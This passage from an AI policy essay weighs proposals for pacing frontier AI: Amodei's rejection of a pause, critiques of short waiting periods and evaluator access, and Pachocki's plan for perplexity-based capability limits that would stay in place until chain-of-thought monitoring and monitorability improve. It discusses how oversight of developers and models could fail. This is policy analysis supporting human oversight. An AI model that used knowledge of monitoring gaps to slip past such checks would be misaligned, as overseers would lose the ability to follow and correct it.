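Amodei (2026) rejects the broader demand in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

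Häggström's arithmetic is correct, so a 14-day wait could not make up for a long delay in building security. A developer would need 26 such waits, or about four 90-day waits, to gain a year. Amodei fairly calls the 14-day wait an experiment and a first small step, but that means his case for safety depends mostly on the legislation he wants and on Anthropic's other work.

Mowshowitz doubts that this is enough. In his response to the essay, he complains that Amodei does not explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or how the company would realise in time that it could not. He supports Amodei's proposals for independent audits, testing and evaluators inside companies, but thinks companies could satisfy them without becoming much safer. He cites the separate compliance document that Anthropic wrote for California's SB 53 as a sign that a company can write one document to comply with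 the law and use another for its real decisions.

His complaint about evaluators' access matters most for waiting periods. He says companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access that the companies promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Someone has to check that researchers are not using a new model during the wait, and an evaluator who can see only some of a company's systems could miss such use.

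### Limits based on perplexity

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed shared limits that developers would not cross until they could monitor AI well enough. He wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in text or code it has not seen. A lower score means better prediction.

OpenAI reports its models' log perplexity on code from its internal systems. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If the logarithms are natural, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37% (e^−0.99), and GPT-4 gave it 40%. A later model, which scored 0.76 (47%), began to solve open mathematics problems that OpenAI had been giving its models for more than a year.

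Pachocki expects other important abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, at about 50%. He does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. That range is an extrapolation, not the limit he wants the industry to adopt (Exame, *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura*, 2026).

His example of a condition for going past the first limit is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which search a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Sam Altman backed the idea, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). In a later post, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the first limit should prioritise monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing.

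This approach would largely solve the timing problem if it worked. Developers would have to finish the safeguard before going further, so it would not matter whether that took three months or three years. Detection could also be quick, because a developer can measure perplexity repeatedly during a training run. A limit would also apply regardless of what caused the progress. OpenAI attributes its steep improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, so an acceleration threshold that depends on AI's contribution might have missed much of it.

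Perplexity is an incomplete guide to danger because it measures pretraining but not the later training that teaches a model to reason and use tools. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of the progress between them, including reasoning models.

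Developers also divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, so one company's score of 0.76 is not comparable to another's. An independent body could prepare a common set of unpublished text and convert the scores to a measure that does not depend on how the text is divided into tokens. But developers would still need to agree on which text best reflects dangerous abilities. A METR employee posting as Tenobrus was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure, but thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

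Deciding where to set the limit is harder. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. If a dangerous ability appears at 0.72 and developers have agreed to stop at 0.70, the condition on monitoring comes too late. A cautious first limit would have to be close to the best models' current scores, which would make it expensive for the companies furthest ahead.

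The proposal also depends on other developers joining. When Pachocki published it, The Vanguard USA found no report that any other company had agreed to it. In their later post, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and asked every leading developer to make the same commitment. OpenAI could start by naming its own limit and the monitoring it would require first, which would give competitors something specific to match.
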